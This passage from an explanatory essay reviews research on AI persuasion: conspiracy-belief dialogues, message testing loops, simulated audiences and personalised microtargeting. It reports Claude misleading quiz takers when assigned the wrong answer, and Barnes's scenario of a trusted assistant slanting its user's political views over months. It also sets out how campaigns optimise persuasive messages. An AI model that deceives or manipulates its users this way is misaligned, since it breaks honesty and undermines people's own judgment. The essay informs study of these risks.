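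The original team has also replicated the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The effect held up when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. It became much weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

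A single tailored message also worked in place of the whole conversation. Participants had already written down their theory and reasons, so the message could address those directly. This suggests that knowing a person's objections matters more than discussing them back and forth.

The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit from conversation, because each of its two groups had about 350 people. If individual changes typically differ from the average by 20 points, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. The 2025 political study found a smaller gain from conversation than that.

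A fixed message does worse when it isn't tailored. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some talked to an AI that argued against their theory, while others read a list of the known facts or chatted about something unrelated. Arguing with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat and about 6 points compared with the list. But the list wasn't tailored to each person's theory, so the AI's advantage over it could come from tailoring, conversation or both.

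Almost nothing was known about the gunman after the attempt on Trump's life, and the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on asking questions and urging people to wait for better information. A persuader can therefore have some effect with few facts, though the effect, in standard deviations, was less than half that found in the 2024 experiment. Two months later, people who had argued with the AI about Trump were less suspicious of the official account of a second attempt on his life, but those who had argued with it about Kirk were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about a later shooting at a Michigan church.

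The style of an argument may matter little as long as the argument addresses the right claim. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Tailoring an AI's case to their information worked about as well as tailoring it to their values, and both worked better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong.

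### When people don't argue back

An AI can answer only the objections people raise, and they seem to raise fewer with an AI than with a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

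Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. If that's right, part of AI's advantage comes from people arguing back less, not from how well it answers objections. Arguing back reminds people why they disagree, and those who stay quiet may lose that protection.

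This may apply less to conspiracy theories. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an AI reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. If those participants also wrote out their reasons beforehand, as in the 2024 experiment, they had already made their case. People may also rely more on evidence when judging what happened than when deciding when to exercise.

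### Ten questions with the same persuader

In a quiz experiment, AI's lead shrank from one question to the next, even though a persuader that never tires should have the greatest advantage when it deals with the same person repeatedly.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for succeeding. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

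| Persuader's task | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was three times as large when it was misleading people as when it was telling the truth. But humans arguing for the right answer already succeeded 85% of the time, which left little room to do better. Of the cases that humans failed to win, Claude won 23% when arguing for the right answer and 16% when arguing for the wrong one, so by that measure its advantage was greater when it was telling the truth. It could still do a lot of harm by lying. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, while those Claude was trying to mislead got 55%.

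On the first question Claude was about 13 points more successful than the humans, but it lost about 1 point with each further question, so by the tenth its lead was about 4 points. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same throughout. Claude's decline came mainly from the questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. After similar experiences with human persuaders, quiz takers followed the humans almost as often as before.

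People therefore seem to have learned to distrust a persuader they had caught being wrong. Liu and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis, and other explanations are possible. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, and its style was more repetitive, so people may have come to recognise its tactics.

In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 clearly beat the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, and its success also declined over the ten questions.

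### Months instead of minutes

The quiz takers could catch Claude out because they already knew some of the answers, but people who ask an assistant for advice often don't know the answer. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes describes an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check. The user comes to trust it on questions they can't check, and lets it summarise the news for them. Such an assistant could mislead its user about politics for a long time without losing their trust.

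This is part of a broader argument that time matters more than skill. Barnes thinks political persuasion has small effects partly because campaigns can't give each person much attention, whereas friends and partners probably influence people far more. Talking to ten million voters for an hour a week each would take about 286,000 full-time canvassers. An AI companion could do that without being any more persuasive than a charismatic partner. Someone who talks to one for half an hour a day spends 15 hours a month with it, 100 times as long as the average conversation in the 2025 political study.

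Barnes adds that a persuader doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently in one attempt. It only has to bring the person back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation shifts someone by s points, and a fraction r of the total shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the shift just after each one approaches

s / (1 − r)

If s is 10 points and 40% survives a month, monthly conversations lead to a shift of about 17 points. With weekly conversations, about 80% survives from one to the next, and the shift approaches 49 points. The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that the twentieth conversation on a subject has as much effect as the first. The calculation also wrongly assumes that persuasion fades at a constant rate. If 60% disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months, but in the 2026 experiments about 15%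 remained after five to ten.

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether influence builds up this way. A direct test would randomly assign people to AI companions that favour different opinions, then compare the users' beliefs after months of conversation.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistants use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, with five models as the assistant, and used software to look for 40 persuasive techniques. The software found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies it examined, compared with 63% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

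The list of techniques is broad enough to include logical argument and encouragement, which people usually want from an assistant. The users were also simulated, so the study can't show that anyone's beliefs changed. An assistant that argues for something in every reply won't move its users in any particular direction if it argues for different things each time. To have the influence Barnes describes, it would have to favour the same opinions month after month, either because its owner wanted that or because its training had left it biased.

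## What does rapid testing of message variants add?

Besides learning from one person's replies during a conversation, a persuader can test versions of a message on thousands of strangers beforehand and keep the one that works best. Between 2013 and 2015 the news site Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article by showing each one to a random share of readers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gives an example about Batman's mental health. When the headline named Batman and ended in a question, 0.27% of readers clicked. When it read "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", 1.20% did, more than four times the share. The example comes from a set of unusually clear results, so most headlines probably differ by less.

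### The testing loop

Suppose a campaign wants people to accept a higher state pension age. It writes 100 variants of a short message, shows each variant to a different random group, and asks everyone to rate the proposal from 0 to 100. The campaign keeps the variant whose group gave the highest average rating, writes 100 new variants of it, and repeats the test.

A language model can write 100 variants of a message in minutes at almost no cost, but paying people to read them costs as much as before. At $20 an hour and three minutes per person, showing each of the 100 variants to 1,000 people costs $100,000.

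The simplest version of the loop is a split test, which assigns the same number of people to every variant throughout, so many people see variants that are plainly failing. As results come in, adaptive allocation sends more people to the variants that are doing best. The campaign could start with 300 people per variant, drop the worst 75 variants, and divide the remaining 70,000 people among the other 25, giving each another 2,800. Some systems adjust the shares after every response. They usually keep sending a few people to variants that are behind, in case a good one did badly early on by chance.

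### How much better is the best variant?

A short formula gives the expected gain from running the best of N variants instead of one picked at random:

gain = σ × r × E(N)

Here σ is the true spread of effects, meaning the standard deviation the campaign would find if it could measure every variant's effect perfectly. r is the correlation between measured and true effects, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. E(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

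Say σ is 1 point, and the campaign shows 100 variants to 1,000 people each. People differ from each other far more than the messages do. If their ratings typically differ from the average by 27 points, chance alone will typically move a group's average by 27/√1,000, or about 0.85 points. Then

r = σ / √(σ² + 0.85²) = 1 / √1.73 ≈ 0.76

gain = 1 × 0.76 × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 points

If the average variant shifts people by 5 points, the chosen one should shift them by about 6.9.

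The campaign will think it has done better than that. The winner's measured effect will be about 3.3 points above average (√1.73 × 2.5), because the variant that comes first out of 100 is usually both good and lucky. The luck won't repeat when the campaign sends the message to everyone else, so on average only 58% (r²) of the winner's measured lead is real. Testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect.

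Testing more variants helps little. Going from 100 variants to 10,000, with 1,000 people for each, raises the gain from 1.9 points to 2.9, so a hundredfold increase in variants and test subjects adds only about half as much again. Doubling the gain from 100 variants would take more than two million variants, because each further improvement requires a much rarer message than the last.

If the number of test subjects is fixed, testing more variants can even make the result worse. The table shows how the result changes when a campaign divides the same 100,000 people equally among different numbers of variants.

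| Variants | People per variant | r | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

With ten people per variant, the best-scoring variant is mostly the luckiest one. Adaptive allocation would improve the results in the lower rows, but it can't fully make up for having too few people.

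Making the variants more varied improves the result more than adding to their number. If σ were 2 points instead of 1, the best of 100 variants would gain about 4.6 points, partly because a wider spread makes good variants easier to identify. A model that writes 100 paraphrases of the same argument therefore gives the campaign much less to choose from than one that finds ten different arguments. The second round of the loop gains less because variants of the first winner will tend to resemble it. If they are as good as the winner on average and have a spread of 0.5 points, the second round adds about 0.6 points.

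### What campaigns found when they tested their own advertisements

The size of σ in practice depends on the messages. Some of the best evidence comes from Swayable, a technology company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States. Political scientists obtained the data from all 146 of its experiments on video advertisements for or against candidates in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not hide the advertisements that failed. Viewers watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate.

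| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | True spread of effects (σ), in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Across the archive, σ was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50% better or worse than average were not unusual. By the formula, a campaign would have to make about 25 advertisements and measure their effects perfectly to find one twice as good as the average. The task is hardest for presidential campaigns. With σ at 0.3 points, 1,000 viewers per advertisement and the same noise as in the pension example, picking the best of ten would gain only about 0.15 points. That might still matter in a race that a few thousand votes could decide.

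The researchers also looked for rules that would make testing unnecessary. Assistants scored 617 advertisements on features that academics and campaign professionals consider important, such as negative tone, new facts, and attempts to make viewers angry. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections showed a feature predicting success consistently. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements raised the candidate's favourability more, but they weren't reliably better at changing votes. Features that had predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

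Testing is valuable if nobody can predict which advertisement will work. The researchers simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million and found that campaigns should spend roughly 10–13% of their budgets on making and testing alternative advertisements. Testing helped rich campaigns most, because they could afford better tests and then show the best advertisement to more people. In the simulations, rich campaigns paid about $50 less per vote than small ones.

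These figures are based on the assumption that the advertisements that do best in a survey also do best in an election, and by the same proportion. No one had tested this directly. Experiments on policy advertisements give it some support, since advertisements that did better in a first test also tended to do better in a second six months later.

Much of this benefit predates language models. Swayable tested advertisements in every Senate race that a leading forecaster rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. AI adds a nearly unlimited supply of variants, but the table above suggests that these help little unless testing also becomes cheaper.

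### Simulated audiences

The cheapest way to test messages would be on a simulated audience. A campaign can give a language model a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old roofer who votes Labour, then show it the message and ask how he would rate the proposal. It can repeat this with thousands of descriptions.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments that researchers had already run on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They were also highly accurate for the many results that weren't public when GPT-4 was trained, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

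In the pension example, testing each variant on 1,000 real people gave an r of only 0.76. If a simulation could rank variants with an r of 0.85, a campaign could test 10,000 variants for the price of the computing and expect to gain about 3.3 points.

But the 0.85 correlation comes from comparing effects across many experiments on different subjects. It is harder to rank 100 messages about pensions than to predict that a strong argument about an unfamiliar policy will move people more than a weak one about abortion. Correlations were lower in very large studies that compared many ways of achieving the same goal, although GPT-4 still did about as well as groups of experts.

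The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* version of the research, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size. This matters when a campaign is deciding whether to send a message, but much less when it is choosing between messages, because doubling every score leaves their order unchanged. He also warns that the ability to predict effects could be misused. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to discourage COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank ones that people have already written.

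Richer descriptions of people make simulations of them more accurate. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and survey answers to predict how they would answer other questions. It was right 72.8% of the time, while participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. With only basic facts such as age, race and politics, Claude was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%).

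A simulation that predicts what people think may not predict what would change their minds. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the people and their simulations. The correlation between the real and simulated effects was 0.92, but with only five experiments, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.2. The simulations based on interviews and surveys typically made the effects about five times too large, and those based on demographic facts made them eight times too large. In one experiment that had no clear effect on people, the demographic simulations showed a clear effect in one direction, while simulations based on survey answers alone showed one in the other. A campaign that relied on either of those would have chosen its message based on an effect that wasn't clearly present in people.

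Predictions also fail more often on some subjects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour with 78% accuracy. The method was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are subjects that political persuaders often address.

Jung and An tested the choice between variants most directly, because they used Upworthy's records of what people clicked. They asked models to pick the winner from each of 2,892 pairs of headlines in which one had clearly beaten the other.

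| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Asking a small open model | 53.7% |
| Asking Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% |
| Training the same small model on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

A much simpler statistical method trained on earlier headlines also did slightly better than Opus 5.5. So a campaign with good records of its own tests may have a more useful simulated audience than one that only rents the best model. But the 86.5% figure overstates the trained model's ability, because the pairs excluded close contests. When it had to pick the best headline from a full set, averaging about four headlines, it succeeded 46% of the time.

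Adding more simulated readers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), Jung and An compared a panel of ten invented readers with a single "generic reader" on Upworthy's headlines, and the panel ranked the headlines less accurately. Training on real responses looks more promising, and not only for headlines. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies that weren't in its training data, the model's predicted answers were 26% closer to people's real answers than before this training.

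### Messages that work only on the simulation

A simulation can be accurate on ordinary messages and still give a bad one the top rating when a very large number are tested. Suppose one variant in 1,000 contains a phrase that greatly raises the simulated ratings but does nothing for real people. A set of 100 variants has about a 10% chance of including such a phrase. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one, and that variant will win, so the larger search leaves the campaign with a message that is no better than average.

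This can't happen in the selection formula, which assumes that errors follow the same bell curve for every variant, so a larger search always helps a little. But language models' errors follow patterns, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that decisions based on simulated people inherit structured errors at scale. Asking the same model 10,000 times makes its average answer more stable but doesn't remove the bias.

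Jung and An found an error of this kind. The small model they used favoured question headlines, although questions reduced clicks. They didn't use it to write new headlines. If someone did, and kept the ones it rated highest, they would probably end up with more questions and fewer clicks.

Persuasion may be especially prone to the problem because simulated people can be too easy to win over. Jung and An cite research in which simulated customers showed half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. A sales pitch perfected on such customers might never be tested against the objections that stop real sales.

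Checking the simulation first gives only limited protection. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in a related setting and then treat the two as interchangeable. A loop that searches for extreme scores moves outside that setting and selects messages unlike those used to check the simulation. These messages may have scored well because of that difference.

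The obvious remedy is to use the simulation only to make a shortlist, and let people choose from it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies a similar compromise for social science, in which researchers use model predictions alongside human data instead of replacing it. Even a poor simulation could be valuable here. Suppose its r is only 0.3, and the campaign uses it to cut 10,000 variants to 100. The shortlisted messages should be about 0.8 points better than average. Testing each on 1,000 people and keeping the best adds about 1.8 points, for a total gain of 2.6. Testing 100 random variants in the same way gains only 1.9. Some shortlisted variants may work only on the simulation, but the tests on people will screen them out.

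### Choosing messages and training the writer

So far, the testing loop has only chosen among messages that a model already writes. Training on measured persuasion could do more because it changes the model itself. Developers would reward the model for messages that persuaded people, so that its typical messages became as persuasive as its best ones used to be, and then repeat the process with the improved model.

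In the pension example, the best of 100 variants gained 1.9 points. To gain 3.8 points only by choosing among variants, the campaign would need those two million variants. But if training raised the model's average message by 1.9 points and left the spread unchanged, the best of the next 100 would reach 3.8, and ten such rounds would add up to 19 points. By then the model might be writing kinds of message it would never have produced at the start.

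The weak point is the assumption that the spread stays the same. A model trained to write one kind of winning message tends to write more and more of that kind, which leaves less variety to choose from. Each round may also leave fewer improvements to find. Experiments have not yet established how quickly this would happen. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among a model's draft replies helped considerably more than training it on successful conversations, but that training taught the model to imitate good examples, not to search for better ones.

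Training also needs far more feedback than choosing between variants, and people willing to provide it are scarce. A developer could use a simulated audience instead, but training would be more likely than choosing to exploit flaws in the simulation, because it pushes the model towards any flaw that earns a reward. A search through 10,000 variants finds a flaw only if one of them happens to exploit it.

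Past tests can also help with future messages only if what works stays fairly stable over time. The campaign archive is discouraging, since a model that had learned which advertisements worked in 2018 might have learned the wrong lessons for 2020. The headline experiments are more encouraging. Jung and An trained their model on headlines from before October 2014 and tested it on later ones, and what it had learned was still useful months afterwards. The model may also have picked up patterns too subtle for the assistants who scored the political advertisements to notice.

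But clicks are much easier to collect than changes of mind. A popular website gets millions of them a day at no extra cost, so companies can already run the loop quickly on clicks, and probably on purchases and donations too. A model trained on clicks learns what people click, which may not be what convinces them. Even closely related behaviours can need separate data. Jung and An predicted with considerable success which short videos people would like, but when they tried to predict from text alone how long people would watch, none of their models did much better than chance.

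## What does modelling each person's psychology add?

Testing finds the message that works best on average, which may not be the best message for a particular person. Personalisation fits the message to what the persuader knows about that person. Political campaigners call this microtargeting when it uses detailed data. Microtargeting became notorious after the 2016 US presidential election, when people learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim advertisements at voters.

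### When personalisation can work

Personalisation helps only if people differ in which message moves them most, not just in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose a campaign for a higher state pension age has one message about support for people who have to stop work early, and another about the cost of pensions to younger taxpayers. The first message moves a roofer by 8 points and an accountant by 4. If the second moves them by 6 and 2, the campaign should send the first to both, and gains nothing by knowing who is who. But if the second moves both of them by 6, the campaign should send the first to the roofer and the second to the accountant. That moves them by 7 points on average, compared with 6 if both get the same message.

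The campaign also has to predict from its data which message each person needs. It can't test this by showing the roofer both messages, because seeing the first could change how he responds to the second, so it has to learn from people who resemble him. It then has to be able to send different messages to different people. A television advertiser couldn't do this even if it knew every viewer's fears, because all its viewers see the same advertisement.

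The formula for choosing among message variants also works for one person. Here σ is the typical size of the person-specific part of a message's effect, meaning what remains after allowing for how well the message works in general and how persuadable the person is. r is the correlation between the differences the persuader predicts and the real ones. If σ is 2 points, r is 0.3 and the persuader has ten messages that are equally good on average, then

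gain = 2 × 0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.9 points

Even perfect prediction would raise this only to 3.1 points. The messages may also differ in their average effect. If one argument beats the others by 2 points with everybody, a persuader who gives it up for a 0.9-point gain from a better fit does worse than one who ignores personal data.

How large r can be depends on what the persuader knows. Campaigns can easily find out someone's age, occupation and party, but two roofers of the same age may oppose a policy for different reasons. Personality is a better guide to how someone thinks and feels. A questionnaire can measure it, and *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which software estimated it from Facebook likes, card spending and phone data. A person's stated reasons reveal the objection itself. A long record of private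 conversation could contain all of this, along with details that few surveys cover, such as whose opinion the person respects and which arguments have changed their mind before.

### What the 64.4% and 81.2% figures mean

Much of the alarm about personalised AI comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, taking randomly assigned sides on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

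Compared with a human who had no personal data, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent, so the odds were 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, or a chance of 1.812/2.812, which is 64.4%. The 81.2% rise in odds would therefore mean that about 14 more people in every 100 agreed.

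The 64.4% figure expresses the same result differently. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. If the two were evenly matched, the figure would be 50%. This figure compares GPT-4 with a human, so it isn't the share of people GPT-4 persuaded in its debates.

Both figures combine the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving it personal data. GPT-4 without personal data had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, and adding the data raised them by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81). Either increase could be due to chance. The original paper reported a statistically significant benefit from the data, but in an *Author Correction* (2026) Salvi and colleagues traced that to a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the data may have made no difference or more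 than doubled the odds. The experiment had only 150 debates of each kind against GPT-4, which was too few to show whether the data helped.

Humans gained nothing detectable from the same data, though they had to read it and use it while the clock was running.

Other researchers have taken the 81.2% figure for the effect of personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues used it to calculate the sample size for their training study, in which GPT-4's tailored texts did no better than neutral ones.

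### Fitted messages against generic ones

To measure what personalisation adds, a study should compare a personalised message with a generic one from the same persuader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made this comparison with 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words in favour of one of four political positions. For some readers it used one to nine facts about them, such as age, religion, occupation and party. For others it used false details or none.

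| Message | Attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.2 |
| Fitted to the reader | 4.8 |
| Fitted to false facts about the reader | 3.1 |

The fitted messages did no better than the generic ones, which came out slightly ahead by a margin that could be chance. Using nine facts about the reader worked no better than using one. On sanctions against China, the generic message clearly did better, by 11.9 points to 7.3. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it, or that GPT-4 may have relied on crude stereotypes of each group. A message built around the reader's religion also has less room for the argument that works on everyone.

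In the last row of the table, the generic message did at least as well as both the correctly and the falsely fitted messages. A study that compared only the two fitted messages might have concluded that personal data helps. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Wrongly personalised messages consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in one study but not in the other. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested persuasion in conversation, estimated the benefit of personal information at only 0.4 points.

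Studies can also mislead when they don't compare personalised messages with generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues ran three experiments with political chatbots that personalised their answers. A later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when a fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, the researchers found no significant difference.

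Targeting has worked better when the persuader learned from measured effects instead of guessing. In an experiment published in 2023 and described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, and trained a model to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then gave each of another 5,000 people the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or only basic information.

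Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Adding more characteristics did not help further. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies, and was smaller still in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign. So people seem to differ in which advertisement persuades them, at least on some issues, but a campaign may need very little data to exploit the difference.

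Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on the 2024 personality research, object that age and party may be the wrong data to use. They argue that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't persuade people who don't care much about that trait, and they would expect tailoring to personality or moral values to work better. Matz and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". Participants chose the advertisement they found more effective in each pair.

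In the larger of the two studies, of 471 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the advertisement written for extraverts by 0.29 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted people's choices, but agreeableness didn't. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no clear difference. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were slightly more persuasive when they matched people's personalities.

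The iPhone studies show that different people like different advertisements, but they don't show that the preferred advertisement changes people's minds. People can like a message without being persuaded by it. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), recent experiments gave charity chatbots different emotional styles and personalities, which changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

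A campaign that has to infer personality also loses accuracy twice, first in estimating the trait and then in using it to choose a message. If its estimate of extraversion correlates at 0.4 with the real trait, and the trait correlates at 0.3 with which message works, then the correlation between the estimate and which message works (r) is only about 0.12. With the same σ and ten messages as in the earlier example, the gain falls to about 0.4 points.

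### Assistants that know their users

Yazan and colleagues tested the sort of personalisation that chatbots already offer. They told 407 people that a fictional city was planning a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For some participants it explained its points using their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

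The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailored explanations or warmth alone made it less persuasive, and combining them only brought it back to about the same level. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. The assistant told people it was tailoring its explanations and used the same arguments with everyone, so the experiment tested only personalised presentation. A persuader that chose different arguments for different people without telling them might do better.

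*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the closest test of an assistant's memory. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third received neither.

People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation didn't increase this effect. It also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions from the AI in a test at the end. After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personalisation. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

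Two smaller findings point the other way. People who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and could be due to chance. If the second is real, memory would help a persuader collect the data that personalisation needs. The chatbot was giving advice and had not been instructed to change anyone's opinion, and the five sessions totalled less than two hours.

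Developers are already designing persuaders for much longer relationships. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for recurring conversations with the same user over several years. The system keeps separate records of past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and how the user negotiates.

### A hundred profiles or one intimate record?

A forum post that sets out a scale of persuaders suggests that about 100 audience profiles would probably capture nearly all the benefit of personalisation. Advertisers, social movements and religions already divide their audiences into groups, and the post suggests that people probably don't differ enough for individual messages to do much better.

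The political experiments mostly support this view. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages moved different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. Seven yes-or-no facts define 128 profiles, so a model that used nine facts about each reader was already working with more than 100 profiles, and this brought no visible benefit.

But those facts were the kind found in a voter database. The landlord who knows that his tenant worries about her mother can say something that would mean nothing to most tenants. No set of ten messages written for the general public would include it, so σ could be far more than 2 points for a persuader who knows someone that well. One forum commenter guesses that someone who knew you well enough could persuade you better than you could persuade yourself.

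A long record could also raise r, because the persuader could learn from the target's own reactions instead of from similar people. Suppose a person's rating varies by 10 points for unrelated reasons each time the assistant tries an argument, and σ is still 2 points. After n attempts with one kind of argument,

r = 2 / √(2² + 10²/n)

Fourteen attempts with each kind of argument give an r of 0.6, so learning about ten kinds would take 140 attempts. The gain would then be about 1.8 points, twice the gain at an r of 0.3. An assistant that someone uses every day could make 140 attempts in a few months, which is impossible in an hour-long experiment. However, it would have to detect each small change of opinion, and what it learned would have to carry over to new subjects. An argument that moved the roofer on pensions may reveal little about what would move him on immigration.

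None of the experiments described here gave a persuader months of someone's private conversations. Only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 review explicitly used personalisation. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own result doesn't rule out a benefit, and expect later experiments to find one.

The answer may also depend on what the persuader wants. The best reasons to raise the pension age are mostly facts about pensions, which are the same for everyone. An intimate record of someone's life could matter much more in persuading them to leave a job, a flat or a marriage, because the best reasons to do so are facts about their own life.

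## Is there a limit to how far words can move people?

Conversation, testing and personal data can each make a persuader somewhat more effective, but sceptics argue that these gains must eventually hit a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how far communication alone can move people. Some limit surely exists, since no speech could get a listener to hold their breath for an hour. But it rules out superhuman persuasion only if it lies close to what the best humans already achieve. Scott Alexander's point that records are rarely limits applies here. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly argues that even if there is a limit to how fast AI can learn, there is no reason to assume it lies at the human level. Sceptics give several reasons to think that persuasion is different.

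### Listeners who evolved to be careful

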